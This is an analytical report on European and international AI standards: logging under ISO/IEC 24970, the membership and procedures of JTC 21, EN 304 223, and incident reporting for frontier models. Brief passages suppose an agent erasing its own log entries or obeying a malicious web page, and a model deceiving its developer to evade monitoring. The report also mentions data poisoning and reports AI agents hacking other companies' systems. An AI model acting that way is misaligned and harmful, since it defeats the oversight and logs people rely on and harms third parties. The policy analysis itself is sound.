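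Cost is a fairly weak objection to logging, at least in hiring. At half a megabyte per application, logs for 2,000 applications take up one gigabyte, which costs next to nothing to store. The introduction to ISO/IEC 24970 warns that logging adds complexity and can slow a system down, which is a serious concern in a car or a camera that must react within milliseconds. The hiring provider's bigger expenses are securing the log and answering requests to see or delete data. It may also have to pay for lawsuits that rely on the log as evidence.

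That last drawback is the main reason to worry about letting providers choose which events to log. ISO/IEC 24970 ties the choice to a risk management process. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* says that the draft European standard for that process requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". The law refers to relevant events, the logging standard to risk, and the risk standard to criteria the provider has written, so a company can truthfully say at each step that it is following the text.

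There are good reasons not to set a fixed list of events. The same standard has to serve a hiring tool and a medical device, and no committee could list the right events for both. Providers know their own systems best. A fixed list would also go out of date, and some companies would log exactly what was on it without considering what else mattered. The draft's introduction acknowledges that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running", and the European text has a clause on continual reassessment.

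The main check on the provider is its duty to explain and justify the criteria. This is useful because a regulator can challenge a poor justification without proving that anyone was harmed. But most of this documentation is not public, and the Act lets providers of hiring systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so in many cases nobody outside the company will read the justification until something has gone wrong. A short list of compulsory events for each high-risk use would help. For hiring, providers could be required to log every automated rejection, the data behind it and every change to the cut-off, and could decide for themselves what else to log.

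### The safety investigator and the political police

A hiring log that stores scores, software versions and extracted fields together in readable form could be useful both to a safety investigator and to a police force that tracks people for their opinions. The investigator might search by what the system did, such as all the applications it scored differently after an update on 12 May. The police might search by who the applicants are, such as everyone who mentioned a banned association.

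ISO/IEC 24970 requires an organisation to identify its security and privacy requirements and to protect information in a way that accounts for the different purposes of different stakeholders. It also mentions removing identifying details and limiting what a log collects, but states only that logs "can be" managed under such limits. The privacy requirements it refers to include those in applicable regulations, which in the EU include data protection law. In a country that legally obliges companies to open their records to the security service, however, a company could follow the same clause and hand over everything.

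The access rules have the same weakness. According to VDE, "governance schemes" determine who can read, write or delete logs. The standard defines these as officially adopted rules, which can come from a regulation, a guideline or even a convention. Both a court order procedure and an interior ministry decree would qualify.

The loss of the common format protects people to some extent. Unlike China's police database standard, ISO/IEC 24970 imposes no fixed schema, so anyone who wanted to search the logs of fifty employers would first have to work out fifty different formats. A labour inspector who suspects that all fifty have bought the same faulty product faces the same obstacle. The committee could have helped the inspector and still protected people by fixing a common format for versions, times, settings and error types, and requiring personal details to stay in a separate file under a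 different key.

The standard could also forbid searches by name without a recorded reason, require a record of everyone who reads the log, and set a maximum retention period alongside the Act's minimum. Some of these rules may already be in the paid clauses on access and privacy. None of them would stop a government that writes its own laws. But if a product already lets anyone search the log by name, the police need only a password. Under these rules, a manufacturer that builds one product for the whole world would have to add that function on request, and its engineers would know what they were adding.

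### Agents that work through many tools

The example so far involves one program that makes one kind of decision. The employer could instead tell an AI agent to fill the post. The agent would search a professional network, read CVs, send them to another company's scoring service, check references on the web, write to candidates and book interviews. If it took 200 steps for each of 2,000 people, it would take 400,000 steps in total, across the systems of perhaps five companies.

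In ISO/IEC 24970, the sources of log data include handoffs between AI systems, communication between a system and its components, and the use of external data. The standard also has terms for the moments when a person takes over or gives up control. Five of these come from ISO/IEC TS 8200, whose project editor in 2024 was Xiaoqi Cao of China, according to SC 42's list. A Chinese editor therefore helped produce vocabulary that investigators could use to establish whether a human was in control.

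The records can be hard to join together. The standard requires links between events only if they are needed to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. A provider can easily argue that it isn't feasible to follow a request into another company's scoring service. Without a shared reference number, an investigator has to match entries by time, but under the standard entries only "should" have a timestamp, of whatever precision is appropriate. If two companies' clocks differ by two seconds and the agent makes five calls a second, the order of up to ten calls is uncertain. The investigator may then be unable to tell whether the agent read a reference before or after it rejected the candidate.

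Re-running the decision made a minimal log workable in the simpler case, but this often fails with an agent. The web page may have changed since March, the scoring service may have a new version, and the agent may take a different route the second time. A minimal log is therefore less useful, and reconstructing what the agent did requires a full log of what each tool returned at the time. The full log is also more intrusive than in the simpler case, because it will include personal data about people who never applied for the job, such as referees and others with the same name as a candidate.

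It may also be unclear who had the duty to design the log. Hiring software is high-risk because its provider intends it for hiring. A general-purpose agent may not be intended for hiring, and its maker may even rule out that use. Under Article 25 of the Act, an employer that turns the agent into a hiring tool can legally become its provider. The employer then has all the duties of Article 12, but only the logging that the original maker chose to build in.

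An agent may also be able to change its own log. ISO/IEC 24970 allows the logging component to sit inside or outside the AI system. The choice hardly matters for a program that only scores CVs, but an agent with permission to manage files on the same machine could delete or overwrite entries while cleaning up, or because it followed instructions on a malicious web page. The draft has a section on monitoring the logging component for anomalies, which might detect this afterwards. Requiring high-risk agents to write to a log they cannot alter would prevent most such changes, and software companies already keep security logs this way.

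## Who drafts Europe's AI standards

JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, wrote the European logging draft, which lets a provider judge how traceable its own system should be. The committee is also writing most of the other texts that will give practical effect to the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of its members, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else was in a meeting or who those people work for. Outsiders have therefore searched LinkedIn for names, and a group inside the committee has circulated a questionnaire. The results differ on whether industry has a majority.

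### Two requests from the Commission

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards in ten areas by April 2025. The AI Act did not become law until August 2024, so for more than a year the experts were drafting standards for requirements that legislators could still change.

The Commission left out ETSI, the third official European standards body. The Commission reportedly believed that American and Chinese companies had become dominant there, according to *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels.

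An amended request in 2025 focused on high-risk systems and moved the deadline to August 2026, the month companies were due to start complying. It requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on, among other things, how they have helped small firms and civil society take part.

The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation for government officials on JTC 21's work, lists five main standards, which cover trustworthiness (including logging), risk management, quality management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. Others deal with datasets, bias and computer vision. The presentation attributes the delay to the difficulty of the subject, the time it takes to reach consensus and the arrival of many experts who had never drafted a standard.

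### How an expert gets a seat

Experts normally take part in JTC 21 through a national standards body. A company, university or charity joins the body, usually for a fee, and sits on its mirror committee for JTC 21. The body can appoint members of that committee to JTC 21's five working groups, where experts draft the text and speak for themselves. National delegations then vote on the draft.

A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory about an expert who defended a comment by a colleague from the same company who represented another country. An anonymous expert described people from seven countries raising their hands to make much the same point, and added, "In fact, you realise they all have the same line manager." Meeting participants hear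 only a speaker's name and country. Consultants don't have to disclose their clients, and some insiders said that large companies hire them to represent countries where the companies have no office.

At ISO and the IEC too, the country that nominates someone can be a misleading guide to who employs them. Corporate Europe Observatory identifies the American-nominated chair of SC 42, the international AI subcommittee, as a vice-president of Huawei's research arm.

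Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations to JTC 21 when the investigation came out. Microsoft and the Irish national body hosted a plenary meeting at the company's Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. Heads of delegation must present the position their national committee has agreed, so Microsoft could not cast three countries' votes as it wished. But they have some room in how they present that position, and one expert said, "You can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object."

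EU law gives four organisations the right to take part but not to vote: ANEC for consumers, ETUC for trade unions, ECOS for the environment and Small Business Standards for small firms. The Commission has no vote either, but seven of its officials are registered as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation.

### Whether industry has a majority

To compile its list, Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for variants of "JTC21". It added people whom others had clearly described in posts as participants, and a few more from sources such as conference biographies, for a total of 143 names.

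| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives, or about 13 people, worked for American companies, about as many as the sample included from all of civil society. Microsoft and IBM had four each. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, but most of those companies had only one representative. All four people from Chinese companies worked for Huawei.

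The investigators could not confirm every membership, and they missed anyone who had left no trace online. They saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions their membership online. That seems too generous, since a consultant looking for clients has more to gain from listing JTC 21 on LinkedIn than a civil servant does. The Commission told them that more than 200 experts were involved. If there were exactly 200, corporations and consultancies together could have held between 39 and 68 per cent of the seats, depending on who the 57 unidentified members were.

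In January 2025 the European Commission acknowledged that industry was in the majority on the committee. In March the committee's task group on inclusiveness surveyed experts about their nationality, gender and the interests they represented. According to the Commission, the results instead showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. The full results are on CEN and CENELEC's internal platform, so the public can't check how many people answered or what counted as independent.

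Consultants may explain much of the disagreement. Corporate Europe Observatory groups them with corporations, which puts industry's share of the 143 people at 55 per cent. If the 24 consultants described themselves as independent in the survey, the same group would be 62 per cent non-industry. Neither classification is obviously wrong, since a consultant might be working for a large software company, a hospital or no particular client. Only a rule requiring consultants to name their clients would settle the question.

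The evidence on national committees is firmer, because a few of them publish lists of their members. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the places on the French, British and Dutch AI committees. Civil society had 4 per cent of the French places and two of the 89 British ones. These committees also decide how their countries vote.

Seats are a poor measure of who does the work. An officer on one national committee said that about twenty people followed the subject and at most five wrote standards. Gornet (2025) found a similar imbalance in interviews with JTC 21 experts for *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a French doctoral thesis. Experts from large companies tended to work in teams. Academics and people from civil society were often frustrated because they struggled to find the time and money to take part. A team can follow several working groups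 at once, but an academic working alone has to choose one and may miss important meetings.

### Funding for civil society

The EU pays the four organisations to take part in standards work of all kinds, from toys to lifts. The European Commission gives these average annual grants:

| Organisation | Represents | Average grant per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million |
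| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Trade unions | €366,000 |

If one engineer's standards work costs a company up to $300,000 a year, ETUC's grant, which covers all the subjects it works on, would pay for little more than one such engineer. The Commission says the grants cover most of the organisations' costs, but those are the costs of the work they already do, not of the work they would need to do to keep up with Microsoft.

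They have still gained some influence. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC has experts in all the working groups, while ECOS mostly monitors. ETUC has led the inclusiveness task group since it started in January 2023, and the group's newsletter is one of the few regular public sources on the committee's work. Other groups have joined too, including 5Rights, which works on children's rights online, and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. In written answers from January 2025, the European Commission (2025) said that experts in fundamental rights were taking part much more than in other product safety work. That is probably true, but standards for products such as lifts rarely require that expertise.

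### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. Anjinho opened an inquiry that September.

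The European Commission replied that it did not hold the experts' affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission also argued that it had to refuse access to minutes and other preparatory documents because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

It also rejected copying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applied to JTC 21, that rule would exclude every company that makes AI systems, along with its expertise. This is a good reason not to exclude people with a conflict, but a weak reason not to require disclosure, since an engineer can declare an employer and still take part.

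CEN and CENELEC answered separately, in an annex to the Commission's reply. They said their internal rules keep working documents within the organisations that cooperate on them, but that every draft goes out for public enquiry. For AI they had gone further than usual, with a website, a LinkedIn group and the newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers.

Anjinho was not fully satisfied, and in April 2026 she asked for a meeting about how the Commission could legally require more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies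 to account, that it reviewed their texts meaningfully before approving them and that it was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged the Commission to press the bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions.

The Ombudsman cleared the Commission but did not judge CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations outside the Ombudsman's remit. The decision leaves the affiliations unpublished.

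### The shortcut of October 2025

By autumn 2025 JTC 21 had missed its first deadline and was likely to miss the second. The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise their committees, first stopped it from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the boards went further in mid-October by creating a small drafting group and allowing some standards to be published without a final vote.

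The drafting group, made up of experts already active in the committee, was to finish six of the most delayed texts. The working groups would then receive each draft "for information and final comments", as CEN-CENELEC put it. Normally a working group has to reach consensus on its own text.

Dropping the final vote can also delay the committee's response to comments. A European standard usually goes to public enquiry, where national bodies vote and anyone can comment through them. The committee then revises the draft to address the comments, and the national bodies vote again. Under the exceptional measure, a draft that passes the enquiry vote can go straight to publication, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version.

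Suppose a consumer group points out during the enquiry that a bias test ignores disabled applicants, and everyone on the committee agrees. The standard could still come out with the faulty test, and companies could rely on it until a revised version replaced it. A national body can at least vote against the draft, while the consumer group can only comment.

In a letter, the leaders of several of the standards projects protested that leaving the texts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). *Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, reports that committee members also warned of serious unintended consequences. CEN and CENELEC did not withdraw the measure. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters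 say* records that they replied the same day that it was "exceptional" and would get the standards out on time.

If only a handful of people write most standards anyway, a small drafting group changes less than it seems to. Anyone with enough stamina could previously become one of those writers, but somebody had to select the members of this group.

The quality management standard, EN 18286, was further along than the six late texts. Its draft went to enquiry on 30 October 2025, and CEN's *prEN 18286* (2025) gave 31 January 2027 as the publication date. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, more than six months before that date, when the logging draft had only just reached enquiry.

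### The new dates

EU legislators then removed much of the urgency by extending deadlines in the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the law's text, and Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) gives the new dates.

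| Rules | Original date | Present date |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The technical boards adopted their shortcut before the Commission proposed the delay. In its December newsletter, ETUC did not expect the proposal to affect JTC 21's work much. But the extra 16 months would have been more than enough to deal with the comments and then hold a second vote on each text.

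EN 18286 is the first standard to support the Act, and the only one the Commission is known to have cited in the Official Journal. The citation took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). A company that follows the standard now has a presumption of conformity, but only for its quality management system, which is the set of procedures it uses to design, check and monitor its products. The presumption does not cover bias, accuracy, logging or human oversight.

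### What the Commission can do about a bad standard

The Commission's main power is to refuse to cite a standard, which then has no legal effect under the Act. For some earlier laws, the Commission relied on outside consultants to assess drafts, including Ernst & Young, which also has people in JTC 21. For AI, it is using its own staff. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, scope and how they fitted together.

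The reviewers use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under it, a standard should leave "no room for arbitrary choices", and its tests should be reproducible. The logging draft might not meet the first requirement if its final version still lets providers decide what level of traceability is appropriate. After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

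If the standards fail altogether, Article 41 of the Act lets the European Commission write its own "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity. A company that does not follow these specifications has to show that its own solution is at least as good. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans to use this power. It said it might issue guidance to fill gaps left by late standards, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards were not good enough.

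The Commission has shown little interest in carrying out the threat. It would need the same scarce experts, many of whom already sit in JTC 21.

### A dispute over the word "risk"

ISO and the IEC had already published a management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, when JTC 21 began work on quality management. An expert active in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that American companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt ISO/IEC 42001. A Microsoft employee who had edited the international text also became the European editor. Adoption would have saved money for companies already using the standard, and a single worldwide standard would appeal to their customers too.

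The difficulty was that risk in ISO/IEC 42001 means risk to the organisation, while in the AI Act it means risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, a company might discover that its hiring software rejects too many applicants over fifty, and that fixing the fault would delay the launch by three months. Under the ISO definition, the company could weigh the lost sales against the unfair rejections and decide that the delay was the greater risk. Under the AI Act's definition, the lost sales would not count as a risk.

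The committee spent more than a year on the dispute before agreeing to go through the international standard line by line, keep what fitted and depart from the rest. The Commission separately ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act's quality management rules, which led to EN 18286.

This is the closest thing to a documented victory over industry in the European texts, but it concerns a concept and a choice of starting document. Public evidence does not link the wording of any particular clause to pressure from a company or a civil society group. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC with arguing for consumer protection in EN 18286 from the beginning, but does not identify a sentence that changed. Several civil society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a difference. They may well be right, but proving it would require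 the successive drafts and the comments on them, which stay on the internal platform.

Companies can also supply a standard's initial text, which leaves even less of a trace because they don't need to request changes to wording that already suits them. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant, said that drafting often begins with an open call for text, and that those who already have an internal policy can submit it. More than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 were highly similar to ISO and IEC standards. Six of the seven international texts with a named editor had one from a company.

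### What a private committee may decide

EU law has relied on standards since 1985. Legislators set "essential requirements", for example that a toy must not catch fire easily, and the standards bodies work out the tests. The European Commission defends the same arrangement for AI, arguing that companies are the main users of the standards and that its own officials check the final text.

Natalia Giorgi of ETUC objects that the AI Act is the first EU law to use harmonised standards to protect fundamental rights. Article 9 of the Act refers to "acceptable" risk without saying how much risk that is, and a standards committee has no test for it equivalent to setting fire to a toy and timing how long it burns.

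Bias is an example of why more engineering does not solve this. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, 50 of the men and 30 of the women meet its stated requirements, and the software selects exactly those 80 people. The software would meet a standard that requires it to select the same share of qualified men and qualified women, but it would fail one that requires it to select the same share of all men and all women who apply, because it selected 50 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women.

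Both tests are easy to run. To choose between them, someone has to ask why fewer women qualified. If the job requires five years' work without a break, women who took maternity leave will fail even though the break may not affect how well they can do the job. Engineers have no special authority on whether that requirement is fair.

JTC 21 can avoid the choice by writing a procedure instead, in which the provider looks for bias, records what it finds and takes suitable measures. Sebastian Hallensleben, then the committee's chair, said that standards bodies tend to prefer process to outcome, which makes an outcome harder to enforce. Shrishak warned that a company could tick every box "and then the harm may still be there". Gornet similarly concludes that standards bodies keep their texts general to be safe, so the standards repeat the ethical principles they were supposed to put into practice.

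The usual complaint about private lawmaking is weaker when a committee tells each provider to set its own limit on differences between men and women, because this passes the decision to the company with the most to gain from a lenient limit. If the committee fixed a maximum difference itself, it would be making a political decision, but a visible one that the Commission could reject and Parliament could challenge. The Commission can refuse a text that leaves the limit to providers because it is vague, but says it has no power to interfere with the technical substance of the drafting, so it can't write in a number.

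Gornet proposes standards for particular uses, such as hiring or medical imaging, instead of standards that cover every system. A committee working only on hiring could argue about maternity leave directly, and it would be easier to see which experts were missing. But a private committee would still make the choice. It would be better to set the most important limits in legislation or common specifications and leave the committee to work out how to measure them. Legislators could have set those limits when they reopened the Act in 2026, but they mainly changed the dates.

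### Who may read the result

The Court of Justice has treated harmonised standards more and more like law. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), it held that they form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their drafting in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), a case brought by two non-profit organisations that wanted free access to standards, the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

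The European Commission reads the second ruling narrowly. A standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so in the Commission's view the right of access starts then and doesn't cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. The European Ombudsman noted that the Court had not decided whether there might be a similar public interest in documents about the drafting process.

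The Commission interprets the ruling as having covered EN 18286 since October 2026. The ruling did not cover the logging draft during the public enquiry, when the full text was on sale.

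## Safety standards that compete: a UK security code and rules for frontier models

The British government turned its code on AI security into a European Standard, EN 304 223, in just over ten months, while JTC 21 took five years to finish its first standard for the AI Act. The code went through ETSI, the official European standards body that the Commission had left out of its request for AI Act standards. Governments that want rules for frontier models, the most capable AI models, have mostly bypassed standards bodies. The EU used a code of practice, California passed a law, and the White House signed an accord with six companies.

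### From a British code to a European Standard

The text began as guidelines that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in November 2023 and 19 international partners endorsed. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Cadzow, the chair of ETSI's committee on securing AI, planned early on to base a standard on these guidelines (Cadzow 2024).

Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, expanded the guidelines into a draft code and asked for views. It received 123 responses, according to the NCSC's *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*. Eighty per cent supported the approach and 11 per cent opposed it, though people who answer a consultation on AI security probably already favour more of it. Respondents mainly wanted help applying the code, so the government added a guide. John Sotiropoulos of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software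 security advice, led work on the guide. In the final *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), the government said it would use the text to help create a global standard at ETSI.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 May to 9 August 2024 | UK government consults on the draft code |
| 31 January 2025 | UK government publishes the code |
| April 2025 | ETSI publishes a specification based on it, TS 104 223 |
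| 8 September to 8 December 2025 | National standards bodies comment and vote |
| 8 December 2025 | ETSI adopts EN 304 223 |
| 30 September 2026 | Deadline for national bodies to publish it and withdraw conflicting standards |

The national bodies came from more than 30 European countries, according to ETSI's *A world first* (2026). ETSI announced that they had formally approved the standard but did not give the vote count.

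ETSI changed little of the British wording. It replaced "your AI system" with "the AI system" in the titles of two principles and dropped "UK" before "consumers" in the definition of end users. It also widened the definition of system operators to include organisations responsible for a system's ongoing maintenance.

The British text was also a state-backed submission. The UK government wrote and submitted it, and says in its *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* that it took "a leading role" at ETSI in creating the standard. The state's involvement is clearer here than in China Telecom's face recognition draft, where state ownership is the only known link. A count of submissions would include the UK government's work as only one or two documents.

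The British text did not arouse the distrust that the NSA's ciphers had in SC 27, although an intelligence agency had also helped write it. Any competent engineer can read a list of security measures and see what each one does, whereas only the NSA could fully explain the design of its ciphers. The British government had also consulted widely before it went to ETSI, and almost everyone involved wanted AI systems to be harder to hack.

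### What EN 304 223 requires

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) arranges its 13 principles by the phases of a system's life.

| Phase | Subjects of the principles |
|---|---|
| Design | Staff awareness of threats; security as a design aim; risk analysis; human responsibility |
| Development | Tracking of assets; infrastructure; supply chain; documentation; testing |
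| Deployment | Communication with users and others affected |
| Maintenance | Security updates; monitoring of behaviour |
| End of life | Secure disposal of data and models |

*ETSI Activities in Artificial Intelligence and Data* (Mueck, 2026) counts 72 provisions under these principles. Those with "shall" are requirements, and those with "should" are recommendations. Many deal with attacks particular to AI, such as data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material where a developer will collect it for training. Developers should therefore record the address of every web page they collect and when they collected it. If someone is later found to have tampered with a page between 3 and 9 May, the developer can check whether it copied the page during that time.

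Several provisions cover logging and monitoring. An "operator" here is the organisation that runs the system, and a system prompt is a standing instruction that guides a model's behaviour.

| Who | Duty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Keep an audit trail covering the operation and management of models, datasets and prompts | Required |
| Developers | Log changes to system prompts and other settings that affect how the system works | Recommended |
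| Operators | Log "system and user actions" to support compliance, investigations and repairs | Required |
| Operators | Analyse the logs for breaches and unexpected behaviour | Recommended |
| Both | Monitor the system's internal states where this could help against threats | Recommended |
| Both | Monitor performance for changes that could affect security | Recommended |

Operators must log what users do, but they don't have to review the logs. A company that runs a chatbot for its staff could conform by keeping every question they ask and never checking the logs for intruders. Of the five blanks in the station example, the clause fills only the first, by defining an event very broadly. It doesn't specify the fields, the retention period or who may read the log. An employee who has asked the chatbot about maternity leave or joining a union has good reason to care about all three. In Europe,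 data protection law limits what the employer can do with the record. If a country without such a law adopted EN 304 223, it would get the logging duty without that protection.

The text offers little to people outside the company. It defines "affected entities" as individuals and technologies that are "not directly affected by AI systems" or by decisions based on them. The "not" looks like a drafting error. Read literally, the definition excludes a job applicant whose CV the software misread, because the decision affected the applicant directly. The applicant isn't an end user either. The British code has the same wording, so neither ETSI's committee nor the vote by national bodies changed it. Even for people who do count as affected entities, the text only recommends that companies support them during and after a security incident. Companies must have a plan for managing incidents, but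 no provision requires them to report incidents to a regulator.

### Uptake

National standards bodies adopt European Standards almost automatically. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), took effect on 31 December 2025, and the Slovenian edition, SIST's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026), followed. These adoptions don't show that any company uses the standard, and there are no published figures on company use.

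Related British schemes suggest that use may be low. In a survey described in SecureWorld's *UK Survey Shows Gap Between Perceived Security, Operational Resilience*, 16 per cent of businesses had heard of the government's code on cyber governance and 22 per cent had heard of its code on software security, both launched in 2025. Few leading companies joined a voluntary cyber pledge despite a minister's appeal, according to *UK cyber pledge draws only a handful of top firms* (2026) from RUSI, a British defence think tank. EN 304 223 is free to download, which is a practical advantage over the ISO and IEC logging standard.

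The standard also lacks legal force. EVS's catalogue lists no directive or regulation linked to it. It is a European Standard but not a harmonised one, so a company that follows it gets no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. ETSI says it is positioned to support the Act's cybersecurity provisions, but JTC 21 is writing its own standard for that purpose.

An earlier British code shows how a voluntary text can become binding. In 2018 the government published a code on the security of connected devices such as baby monitors. ETSI turned it into a specification in 2019 and a European Standard in 2020. The code's first demand, a ban on universal default passwords, has been British law since April 2024. The RUSI analyst sees this as a common pattern in British cyber policy, which tends to move from consultation to code to voluntary pledge to regulation. If too few companies sign up, the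 government can cite that as a reason to legislate. On this view, poor uptake of EN 304 223 could help make it compulsory.

### What developers of frontier models must report

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53 both include a duty to report serious incidents to the authorities, which EN 304 223 lacks.

Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the EU code, with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives developers a recognised way to meet their compulsory duties under the AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers send their reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The deadline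 for the first report on an incident is counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Incident under the EU code | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

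The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Apart from the five-day category, the limits resemble those for high-risk systems.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

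The EU code and SB 53 require developers to report different events. If thieves copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) but nobody has yet been harmed, the EU code gives the developer five days to report the theft. SB 53 doesn't require a report unless the theft leads to death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, SB 53 requires a report when the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The EU code might not require one, because it mostly defines serious incidents by the harm they cause.

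In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Such an intrusion could well be a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code. California would probably not require the developer to report it unless it injured someone, caused catastrophic damage or involved deceiving the developer.

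California's higher threshold may also leave out some capable models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) points out that such thresholds need regular revision, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. A developer with an efficient method could stay below 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and California's rules would not apply to it.

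Outsiders will see little of what developers report. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised annual summary. This protects trade secrets and details that attackers could use, but it also means a lab may not learn about a dangerous fault until long after a rival reports it. Members of the public can send the office their own reports, which the job applicant could not do under the European logging draft.

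### The White House accord

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. They agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. They also said they would work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The accord contained no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

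By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House statement on these deadlines. The companies also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January.

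These are not technical standards in ISO's or ETSI's sense, because no recognised body has to agree them. Each company seems free to write its own, and the published commitments don't require the six texts to match. A company could satisfy the accord by writing down what it already does. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline. Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the accord leaves room for later federal legislation.

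### Work to turn these rules into standards

Little of this has reached the formal committees. Under the AI Act, developers can rely on the code of practice until a harmonised standard replaces it. But the Commission's request to JTC 21 focuses on high-risk systems, and none of the committee's five main standards deals with incident reports from frontier developers.

The SC 42 project closest to rules for frontier models is a guideline on generative AI, which China proposed and which is now a committee draft. It will offer only guidance, so it can't require anyone to report an incident.

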